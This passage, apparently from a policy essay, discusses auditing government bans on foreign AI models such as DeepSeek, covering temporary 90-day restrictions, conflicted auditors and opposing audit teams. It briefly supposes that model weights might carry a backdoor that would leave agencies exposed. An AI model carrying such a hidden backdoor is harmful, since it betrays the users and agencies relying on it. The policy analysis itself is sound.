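The 7% threshold applies to the danger, not the motive. Even if a government was 80% likely to have acted for its home developers, it could still be right to keep the ban if the danger was probable enough and large enough. The audit would then be a reason to take the decision away from the people who made it and to remove any part of the ban that the danger does not explain.

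A temporary restriction can protect the public while inspectors work. Officials could impose a 90-day ban on the use that poses the suspected threat, let it lapse unless they give reasons for renewing it, and postpone any wider restrictions until the audit ends. For DeepSeek, that would have meant removing the hosted service at once and examining American-hosted copies later. If the weights did contain a backdoor, agencies using those copies would stay exposed to it for three more months. Banning a safe product can also do lasting harm, because customers who replace it during the 90 days may not come back. A domestic developer could win the market through a restriction that inspectors later found unjustified.

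### Auditors with a stake

The people best placed to run an audit often have an interest in its result. The Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and its standards institute both have seats on the American exclusion council. A private auditor may have AI companies as clients. Outside experts may own shares in those companies or hope to buy them, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to list on the stock market, according to The Decoder.

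Disclosing these interests helps, but it does not stop someone from choosing factors that produce the answer they expected. Auditors can limit that by fixing the starting odds and the factors before they open the file. Some scores would be crude, because an unforeseen document may turn up. Auditors would also have to publish a reason for every later change.

A government could also appoint two teams with opposite leanings, for instance one nominated by companies that use foreign models and one by the security agencies. This would roughly double the cost, and few people have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to serve. If the teams reported 20% and 70%, the government should publish both figures with the factors behind them. If it published only the 45% average, readers couldn't tell whether the teams disagreed about a document, which more evidence might settle, or about how much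 to trust the government before reading anything.
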